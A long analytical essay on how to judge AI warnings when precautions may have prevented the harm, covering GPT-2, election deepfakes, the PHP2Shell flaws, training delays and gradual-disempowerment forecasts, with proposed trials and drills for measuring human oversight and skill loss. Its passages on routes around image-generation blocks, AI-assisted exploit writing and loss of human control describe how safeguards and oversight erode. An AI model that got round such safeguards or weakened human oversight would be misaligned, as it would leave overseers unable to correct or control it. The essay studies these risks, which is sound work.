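The AI warnings that people have acted on fastest have mostly been about misuse and security, such as fake news written by software or attacks on web servers. These cases show how people judge an AI warning when the harm doesn't appear, but they are poor evidence about whether delegation is dangerous, because structural risk builds up slowly and doesn't require an attacker. Hardly any of the forecasters gave separate risk estimates for different levels of action, so anyone judging their warnings has to rely on whatever evidence survived.

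### GPT-2 after the restrictions ended

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in the same style for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, about twelve times the size of the small one, in November.

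Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reviewed the experiment for OpenAI in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They found people discussing misuse in the public forums they monitored, but no evidence of anyone carrying it out. This alone is weak evidence about the risk, because outsiders had only the smaller versions for most of that time, and the staged release may be why no misuse was found.

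The period after the full model became available is more informative, because the threat was the same but the precaution was gone. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original less than three months later. From then on anyone could use a model of that size without restrictions, and no wave of GPT-2 propaganda came to light. The delay may have given others time to prepare, and OpenAI did build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But that would explain the absence of a propaganda wave only if websites had used such detectors widely, and there is little sign that they did.

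The warning about GPT-2 was therefore most likely a false alarm. The broader warning about language models was more accurate. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that had used its much stronger models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles, though none had gained much of an audience. OpenAI had also defended the staged release as practice for more dangerous models. That may be a good reason, but nothing that happened with GPT-2 could have shown it was wrong.

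### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made convincing fakes easy to make and many countries were about to vote. That month voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

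Precautions followed quickly. Twenty technology companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to work against deceptive AI content in elections. The US telecoms regulator ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent, and later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million. AI companies also blocked requests for pictures of candidates. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 of them in the month before the American election.

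The flood of deepfakes did not come. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections that WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI and concluded that it was modest, since an actor or a video editor could have done the job. They argue that misinformation succeeds because people want to believe it, so cheaper production changes little.

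The blocks on candidate pictures probably did little to keep the number down. Anyone could run a free image generator without such blocks on a home computer, and from August 2024 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, readily made pictures of candidates. People determined to deceive voters would have switched to those tools and produced the deluge with them. The 250,000 refusals don't measure how much deception was prevented, because many of the requests were presumably jokes.

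The fine's effect is harder to judge. Anyone who cloned a candidate's voice for such calls risked a fine, whichever software they used, so users of unrestricted tools can't serve as a comparison group that the fine didn't affect. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence is also weakest for such calls, because their 78 cases are ones that journalists noticed, and private calls and messages leave fewer traces than public posts. Their review is good evidence against the prediction that fakes would overwhelm the elections, but much weaker evidence that few people received one.

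### Two flaws in the language behind most websites

PHP is the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

An outside audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024, as Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The developers could not agree on a fix that would not break other software, and the work kept stalling because nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a break-in. That changed on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. Calif had found the first flaw with help from an OpenAI model, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, and Google's security team Wiz found the flaws independently a few weeks later with models from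 Google and OpenAI.

The second discovery suggests that keeping quiet about the flaws would not have kept websites safe for long. If two teams could find them within weeks of each other, a hostile team could probably have found them too. Calif had used only models that anyone could get, although it thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

For about ten weeks the developers prepared fixes in secret and passed them to large web hosts. Then rumours spread online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, brought its announcement forward by a day. The European Union's and Britain's cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services.

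Attackers had already started. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attempts, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency, said its planners had expected attackers to be much faster.

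By 23 October, dozens of experts had told Greig (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, 2026) that no attack had succeeded and that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack, then withdrawn the report. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim about a European government agency two days later.

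### What the decoys recorded

Security researchers run decoy servers, called honeypots, that hold nothing of value, to record attacks. An unpatched decoy faces the same attackers as a real site whose owner ignored the warning, so it serves as an untreated comparison. Leaving it unpatched also hurts no one, whereas silencing a hospital alert could hurt patients.

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes simple decoys that record requests but cannot be broken into, so they show only that people tried. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, used decoys running real, unpatched PHP and recorded 35 break-ins, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Karimi could trace each one from the attacker's request to a command prompt that opened on the server. But Karimi had deliberately made the attack easier by using a single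 process to handle all requests, while most busy sites run many.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the longest count. Its decoys recorded 209,276 attempts from 21 to 28 October and two successes, both on the last day and from the same address. Most attackers were using tools that did not work, so dividing successes by attempts gives a misleading success rate of one in 100,000. The one attacker whose tool worked needed less than twenty seconds each time.

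Real break-ins came to light on the same day. The Israeli security firm Dream found that an attacker with suspected links to China had taken full control of 25 servers on 25 October, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the attacker searched for firewalls of one brand, found about 19,000, narrowed them to 240 with the right software in four countries, and ran a custom attack that worked on about one in ten of those. The attacker's machines had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, installed, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them.

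The warning had bundled several predictions together, and the unpatched machines allow us to judge them separately:

| Prediction | What unpatched machines showed by 28 October | Precaution that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can break in | They did, on decoys and about 25 real servers | Installing the fix |
| They will do so within hours | No confirmed success until about 25 October | Taking sites offline before the fix was ready |
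| They will break into sites everywhere | No sign of it | Asking every site to act the same day |

So the case for installing the fix is strong, and the case for going offline looks weak in hindsight. Going offline may still have been reasonable on 20 October, because a working fix was a day away and nobody knew how fast attackers would learn to exploit the flaws. The precaution did very little harm to a small museum that closed its website overnight, but it did a good deal more to a bank whose customers could not reach their accounts.

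### Did the precautions prevent a mass attack?

The security researcher Troy Hunt thinks not. In *Weekly Update 527*, Hunt (2026) points to the huge number of abandoned sites. He argues that attackers would have broken into these if the flaws had been easy to use, whatever other site owners did. Greig also cites evidence that many systems are neglected. One count found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP's developers no longer update, and the network company Cisco estimates that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a fix.

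Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives the response more credit than Hunt does. Whittaker had expected a wave of break-ins and thinks the ten weeks of secrecy probably prevented many. Hunt's comparison misses this effect because secrecy also protected the abandoned sites. But secrecy doesn't explain well why those sites mostly stayed unharmed after 21 October, when they were still vulnerable and anyone could study the fix and work out the flaws. Whittaker's other explanation, which Hunt shares, is that the flaws were hard to exploit.

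The lack of reported break-ins at abandoned sites is strong evidence against the risk only if such break-ins would probably have become known. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that attackers could reliably break into ordinary unpatched sites within a week. If there was only a 5% chance of hearing nothing when attackers had that ability, the formula for a quiet outcome lowers the estimate from 50% to about 5%. But nobody watches abandoned sites, and a careful intruder leaves few signs. If the chance of hearing nothing was 40%, the estimate falls only to about 29%.

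Hunt was also writing on 27 October, the day before GreyNoise's first success and the report of the 25 servers. Attackers can overcome the difficulty. SC Media UK reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has an unpublished attack that its chief executive says works against ordinary production servers with their usual protections switched on. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), whose data end on 25 October, likewise found no mass exploitation, and attributed this to the lack of a public attack that worked reliably on a standard setup. That explanation implies that abandoned sites will suffer if such an attack becomes public, a prediction others can check.

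A better test would compare real sites by when they installed the fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* records the day each service it scans first appears with a fixed version. Investigators could match those dates with later discoveries of break-ins to compare sites that acted on the first day, sites that waited a fortnight and sites that never acted. Sites that act early are probably better run in other ways, so investigators should compare sites that were similar beforehand, such as customers of the same host. The argument will go on until somebody does this. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the scare had been an emergency or an overreaction.

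### Another Y2K, or another cyber-doom scare?

People who call AI fears another Y2K usually mean that experts predicted a disaster, everyone spent money and nothing happened. In 2013 the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" exaggerated the danger of cyberattacks, and he has since described fears about AI as a similar panic. Chuck Davis makes a narrower complaint in Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem*. He accepts that PHP2Shell was serious, but argues that a flaw can be serious without being urgent for everyone, and that the word "emergency" stops being useful when people apply it to every flaw.

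In *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander rejected the comparison with past scares. He argued that people have worried about many things, some of which happened and some of which did not, so one failed warning on another subject proves almost nothing about AI.

Alexander is right about warnings on unrelated subjects, but the sceptics have a better argument in the record of similar warnings. Two warnings that AI would flood the public with convincing fakes, in 2019 and 2024, greatly overstated what followed, and precautions can't explain the gap in either case. It is reasonable to trust the next warning of that kind less, but not to distrust a report of a software flaw for the same reason. The people who warned of fakes were guessing how millions of people would behave, whereas Calif had an attack that worked.

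PHP2Shell resembles Y2K, though it is closer to the modest version that the tests supported than to the panic people remember. In both cases the fault was real and common, the worst forecasts failed, and most of those who had done nothing got through the first week. But most of the danger from Y2K had passed within a few months of the date. Attackers, unlike the Y2K bug, can learn, and the PHP flaws remain in every server that nobody has fixed. One quiet week is therefore weaker evidence about the danger of PHP2Shell than a quiet January 2000 was about the danger of Y2K.

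The cyber-doom charge fits the headlines of 20 and 21 October more than the technical warning. Sceptics quote the prediction that the internet would collapse, while defenders point out that the flaw was real. Davis's distinction would have helped if the agencies had said in advance which sites needed to act within hours and which could wait for the weekend.

### A six-week delay that buys two or three days

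Defenders of a warning who say a precaution prevented harm also need to show that it was large enough to do so. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

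Such a gap is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and the delay does not bind its competitors. Suppose a forecaster had expected some dangerous capability by 1 June 2027. If the delay pushed it back by three days, that could explain why the capability had not appeared by 3 June, but not why it was still absent in September. By then, either the forecast was wrong or something else had intervened. Even if the full six weeks carried over, the delay could explain the absence only until the middle of July.

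This check covers only the timing of capabilities. Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security work, which might prevent the theft of a model without delaying any capabilities. To claim credit for preventing a theft, it would need a record of attempted break-ins that the new defences had stopped. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That pause could matter more than the training delay, and it can be compared with what happens if rivals release models of similar strength with weaker filters. If criminals make little use of those models, Anthropic's pause was probably not what kept misuse down.

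### A warning with the evidence withheld

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and gives no methods. It describes no immediate threat to the public and says the findings do not apply to the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move to those standards by the middle of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move.

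If everyone switches in time and no attack comes, people will argue as usual about whether the warning was justified. This warning is easier to judge than the others in one respect, because changing to a new algorithm does not repair the old one, just as sheltering from a tornado does not stop it. Once the companies publish the weaknesses, mathematicians can check them, however many people have switched by then. Britain's cyber agency, which the American government had briefed, has already confirmed that the discovery is valid and affects algorithms in use.

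The seriousness of the threat is more open to dispute, but the companies could put their assessment on record now without helping an attacker. They could write down which algorithms and key lengths are vulnerable, what an attack would cost today, and how soon they expect someone else to find the same weaknesses. They could then publish a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would expose any later change without revealing the contents. The fingerprint should not rely on any method they have found to be weak, and sealed copies with two or three outside institutions would be a sensible backup.

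Researchers could also set up the equivalent of decoys by publishing messages encrypted with the old algorithms and offering a prize to anyone who reads one. If someone won, that would show that outsiders could mount the attack. An unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence that nobody could, because a spy agency that could read the messages would be very unlikely to reveal this for the money. Spies can also store encrypted traffic today and read it years later, so a lack of known attacks in 2027 would not prove that secrets sent in 2026 were safe.

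The companies should also set a date for opening the sealed document. Otherwise they could publish it only if it made them look farsighted.

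## Warnings about delegating decisions to AI: a test that survives action

When an organisation heeds a warning about delegating decisions to AI and delegates less, both the danger and the evidence for it shrink. But unlike a warning about the ozone layer, of which there is only one, this warning applies to many organisations, so some can act on it while others wait. Comparing the two groups makes a fair test possible, at least for warnings about individual organisations.

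### Three indicators and how to misread them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, gave the best-known version of the warning, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that need weakens, and voting and consumer choice give people less control. Losses in one area can deepen losses in another, since economic power shapes both culture and politics. They fear that humans could lose influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, even without a sudden takeover by AI.

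In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation, proposed watching for trends in how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is.

A more formal measure underlies these. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, count "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form one, so there are ten such trios. If two members hand their votes to AI systems, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. Counting votes can still miss what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, in which people keep all the votes but an AI chooses the options they vote on.

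The main objection is that heavy use of AI can also make people more powerful. Boudreaux told RAND that he can now write apps and build simulations, which he never thought he could do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues include distinguishing helpful uses from harmful ones among their research priorities. How people manage without AI is a more useful question than how much they use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, grades dependency this way, from users who function normally without AI to users who struggle.

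Override rates are especially easy to misread. An Anthropic study of its coding agent found that experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. Judged by approvals, these users had given up control, and judged by interruptions they had become more watchful. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, as these invented figures for 1,000 decisions show:

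| | Wrong recommendations | Share that reviewers catch | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, weak AI | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Careful reviewers, better AI | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Careless reviewers, weak AI | 100 | 19% | 19 |

The last two offices have the same override rate, although one is working well and the other lets 81 errors through. A supervisor can tell them apart by slipping 100 wrong recommendations into each office's work. The careful reviewers will catch about 95 and the careless ones about 19. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests such tests. A commenter there adds that oversight can also fail after a reviewer spots the problem, because the organisation fears liability or responds too slowly, so supervisors should also record what happened after each flag.

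### Two equations for losing a skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate when delegation becomes dangerous. Their model follows two quantities. *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The first equation gives the change in capability:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first half describes learning. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*), they learn faster if they already know something (*H*), and they learn more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The small number *ε* lets a complete beginner start learning. The second half describes forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants *α* and *β* set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

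The second equation gives the change in delegation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here *K* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and take work back when it is worse. They also copy others, whose average delegation is *D̄*. The constants *γ* and *δ* set the strength of these two motives, and the factors *D* and 1 − *D* keep the share between 0 and 1.

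With the model's standard settings (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03), someone at 80% of full capability can delegate about a quarter of their work without getting worse. If they delegate half, their capability falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the next time step. Being less capable gives them more reason to delegate, which lowers their capability further.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability:

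| AI capability (*K*) | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 80% |
| 0.85 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 4.5% |

They put the critical threshold near *K* = 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. In the equations without random variation, the state in which people keep their skills remains stable until *K* reaches 1. The collapse comes earlier in the simulation because chance pushes people out of that state. The outcome also depends on where people start. The simulated people begin at about 80% capability and delegate about 10% of their work, so different starting values would presumably move the threshold.

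Park and colleagues write that existing data support the model's decay rates but not its threshold, which they call a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

By their own measure, AI has already passed the threshold. They estimated *K* by dividing an AI's score by that of human experts on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, and averaging the results. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a lower estimate of its law result, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Human capability has not visibly collapsed since, but this doesn't refute the model, because its time step has no fixed length. The simulation's forgetting rate is 0.03 per step. They fitted a rate of 0.02 a week to endoscopists, which would make 200 steps last about six years, and 0.002 a month to airline pilots, which would make them last 250 years if learning slows in proportion. The collapse could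 therefore be due in 2029 or in 2273, which makes it hard to say when the warning would have proved wrong.

### Does a fifth of the work keep the skill alive?

Park and colleagues recommend that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, for example by keeping one day a week free of it. They report that this preserves 92% more capability. That percentage is correct, but it makes the benefit look large because the starting point is so low. With *K* at 0.9, final capability rises from 16% to 31% of the maximum, well short of their 50% threshold for resilience. Two AI-free days a week raise it to 53%.

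How people use AI on the other days matters too. In the experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), using AI less was not enough to preserve learning. But people who received feedback on how their AI use was affecting their practice did almost as well when they later worked without AI as people who had never had it.

The claim that lost skills are gone for good is the weakest part of the model. *The enrichment paradox* states in its supplement that someone starting from zero, with all AI removed, would need about 2,000 steps to reach half of full capability. Solving the first equation with the stated values gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Capability takes about as long to fall from 80% to 5% under full delegation. People in the model stay trapped because of the second equation, under which they keep delegating as long as the AI is better than they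 are. An organisation that can order its staff to take the work back therefore has a better chance of recovery than the word "irreversible" suggests.

Park and colleagues also propose watching skill measurements for critical slowing down, the sluggish recovery that preceded some of the lake blooms. This will be difficult because few employers test unaided skill even once a year, whereas the lake researchers had daily readings. The researchers also pushed their lakes gradually, while one new model raised *K* from 0.57 to 0.86, and a system pushed that fast can tip before any trend shows. Records of who did which task, which many organisations already keep, might show the slowing earlier than skill tests would. In the equations, a more capable AI doesn't change the basic speed of relearning near the healthy state, but it does make people slower to take work back after a spell of extra delegation.

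### The Polish endoscopists

Park and colleagues fitted forgetting rates to four examples, using a single number for each, so the model could hardly have failed to fit. One example was a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The supplement describes the doctors as using AI continuously for three months, but the original study describes their use differently.

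Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Of the study's 1,382 colonoscopies after AI was introduced, the doctors did 648 (47%) without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later group (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

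If the doctors lost that much skill while doing almost half their work unaided, the advice to keep 20% free of AI looks far too weak. If they did not lose that much, the model should not include the figure.

Several details suggest that something besides skill changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, lower than their rate without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be chance. Earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight points, so a change in the patients or a faster pace of work could plausibly explain part of the fall. Most of the fall came from the five women in the group, whose rate dropped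 from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the same worry. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. The less experienced doctors found more with AI and showed no significant loss after it was removed. These results are reassuring, but the trial was too small to settle the matter. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

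*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people learning in the first place. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some volunteers an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On three further problems, those who had used the AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. This first experiment probably exaggerated the gap, because it screened out weak volunteers more effectively in the group without AI. When a second experiment screened everyone beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Volunteers who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Volunteers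 chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly cautions that such results do not establish lasting loss. Sceptics also have a good argument from the history of calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. It leaves open whether AI is different because it takes over the composing as well as the calculating. For now, a warning that an organisation will lose its skills is plausible but unproven, which is a good reason to test it.

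### Forty agencies, an invented example

Suppose 40 government agencies use AI to decide benefit claims. An alert fires at an agency when its staff miss too many planted errors, and it fires at 20 agencies. The recommended action is for staff to decide claims without AI one day in five. Eighteen months later, inspectors check whether each agency's staff can still decide claims to the required standard without AI. The numbers are invented.

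| | Agencies | Lost unaided competence |
|---|---|---|
| **If every alerted agency acts** | | |
| Alert, acted | 20 | 2 |
| No alert | 20 | 2 |
| **If a lottery picks half of them to act** | | |
| Alert, acted | 10 | 1 |
| Alert, did not act | 10 | 6 |
| No alert | 20 | 2 |

If all 20 act, the alert looks worthless, because alerted agencies do no worse than agencies without an alert. The lottery shows that the alert was good, since 60% of the alerted agencies that did nothing lost their competence, against 10% of those without an alert. It also suggests that the action worked, because only one of the ten alerted agencies that acted lost its competence.

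The finding about the alert is more secure than the finding about the action. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if there were no real difference. That probability is about 0.007 for the alert (6 in 10 compared with 2 in 20) and about 0.06 for the action (6 in 10 compared with 1 in 10), just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the action does cut the risk from 60% to 10%, a trial with ten agencies in each group would meet that threshold less than half the time. With 20 agencies in each group, the same proportions would give a probability of about 0.002.

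Holding back ten agencies probably caused about five of them to lose their competence, and claimants might have received wrong decisions as a result. As with the hospital alarms, the lottery is easiest to defend when trainers can help only ten agencies at a time. Otherwise all 20 could act, with a lottery deciding whether each keeps 10% or 40% of its work free of AI. Park and colleagues' simulation predicts a final capability of 22% at the lower level and 53% at the higher one, so if both groups did equally well, that would be evidence against the model.

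### What to write down before acting

The trial is convincing only if the forecaster commits to the terms beforehand. For the 40 agencies, the record might read:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast without and with action | 60% of alerted agencies lose unaided competence if they do nothing, 10% if they act |
| Time horizon | 18 months from the alert |
| Thresholds | The alert fires when staff catch fewer than 70% of planted errors. Competence is lost when they decide fewer than 85% of test claims correctly |
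| Size of the action | One working day in five without AI, confirmed from computer logs |
| Comparison units | Ten alerted agencies that a lottery holds back, named in a sealed list, and the 20 without alerts |
| What would count as failure | Two or fewer losses among the ten held back, or four or more among the ten that act |

The limits in the last row come from the forecast. If the risk without action really is 60%, ten agencies will suffer two or fewer losses only about once in 80 trials. If the risk with action really is 10%, four or more losses will be about as rare. A forecaster who misses either limit can still blame bad luck, but not very convincingly.

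The record has to include the size of the action because agencies may do less than they promise. If the logs show that an agency kept one day in twenty free of AI, its loss is weak evidence for or against the forecast for one day in five.

Some theorists already say what would refute their predictions. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that unaided performance holds up until delegation passes a certain point and then drops sharply, and says that a straight-line decline would refute this. Most warnings in this field are less clear about what would refute them, but this one would be easier to test with a date and a rule for how straight the line must be. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that organisations which make AI easier to deploy without strengthening human control will see fewer meaningful interventions by people. Planting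 errors for people to catch would help show whether a fall in interventions was harmful or just the result of better software.

### Switching the AI off on purpose

Inspectors can test whether an agency could cope with a breakdown by switching the AI off for a day and seeing how the staff do. The Norwegian trial was in effect a long drill of this kind, and the Polish centres' days without AI were a series of short ones. Park and colleagues compare such exercises to fire drills and note that American regulators already advise airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

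Staff can do a drill on copies of old claims whose correct outcome is known while the AI keeps handling the real ones, so no one's benefits are put at risk. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, inspectors would need about 200 claims before and 200 after, which a medium-sized agency could manage in a few days. Inspectors should also test newly hired staff, who may never have learned to do the work alone. The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, so their results are weak evidence about people who train with AI from the start.

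Staff should begin the drill with an empty file. If they get three options that the AI drew up beforehand, inspectors will learn whether staff can choose among them, but not whether staff would have thought of a fourth.

A poor result on the first morning may only mean that people are out of practice. Inspectors can find out by letting some teams continue without AI for several weeks. If accuracy soon returns to 90%, people only needed a little practice. If it stays low, the agency may need to hire or retrain people before it can take the work back. Moon and Boudreaux likewise recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, including the expertise and institutional knowledge it depends on.

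Drills also slightly affect what they measure, because they give people practice. One day a month is about 5% of working days. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*, making the AI unavailable 5% of the time raised final capability from 13% to 16%, and making it unavailable 25% of the time raised it to 35%. So short monthly drills should leave the held-back agencies close to untreated, but weekly drills would give them a weaker version of the treatment.

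### What can go wrong with the trial

**Agencies may act before the alert.** In spring 2020 many people stayed at home before their governments told them to, and managers who expect an alert may also act early. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians already worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Suppose that four of the ten agencies whose alerts are held back start practising on their own and cut their risk to 10%. Expected losses in that group would fall from six to four. A result of four losses against one has a p-value of about 0.30, so a good remedy would look unproven. Silent alerts and sealed forecasts would help, and computer logs would show who had changed their habits anyway.

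**Help may spread to agencies that don't act.** If the agencies that act complain to their software supplier, the supplier may change the product for everyone, as software companies did with Y2K patches. That would help claimants, but it would shrink the difference the experiment is trying to measure. A lottery among suppliers instead of agencies would avoid this, but 40 agencies might share only six or eight suppliers, far too few for a clear result.

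**The harm may take too long to appear.** A forecaster might expect 60% of agencies to lose their competence within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, only about 13% will have done so after 18 months, and the trial will show almost nothing. Testing for smaller declines along the way helps, but it works less well if skills hold up for years and then drop suddenly, as both *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* and Park and colleagues expect. Agencies that were about to fail would then still do well on the early tests. The best protection is to include some agencies that started delegating years earlier.

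People may disagree about what counts as a loss. Few would object if an office lost the ability to add up columns by hand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence or temporary delegation is not enough for permanent disempowerment, and that what matters is whether people can still, through suitable institutions, shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. An agency could fail every drill and still answer to a parliament that can order it to change course, or pass every drill while nobody outside it can successfully contest a decision. The trial can only test for loss as the record defines it, so sceptics and defenders should agree on the definition beforehand. If they can't, they can record two definitions and score the trial against both.

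**Staff may learn to game the indicators.** If managers demand an override rate of at least 5%, reviewers can meet it by changing details that make no difference. They can also leave files open to lengthen the recorded decision time. A ministry can make each system appear to have less authority by splitting one system into four. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, but staff may learn to recognise the errors, so supervisors should vary them and model them on mistakes the AI has made. Unannounced drills are harder still to game, and practising all year to pass them is what the warning was meant to achieve.

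### When the warning is about the whole society

None of this can directly test the claim that humanity is losing its influence, because we can't observe a world in which people ignored the warning. Comparing countries would help only a little, because AI products, investment and culture cross borders, and a cautious country may come under pressure to follow a less cautious competitor.

People's reactions make the forecast harder still. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Jedlička expects people to anticipate the change, argue over it and resist it. If they do, the warning could defeat itself across a whole society. But this resistance is also a forecast, and sceptics who rely on it should say what form it will take and by when. Otherwise they could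 respond to any loss of control by saying that the resistance had not yet arrived.

The best available reply is that forecasters can earn a record on local warnings and should present the society-wide warning as a chain of claims, some of which others can test. One version of the chain, with invented probabilities, shows how much such tests would be worth:

| Claim | Probability if the claims above it hold |
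|---|---|
| Widespread delegation erodes people's unaided skills | 80% |
| Institutions then respond less to people | 50% |
| Losses in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another | 50% |
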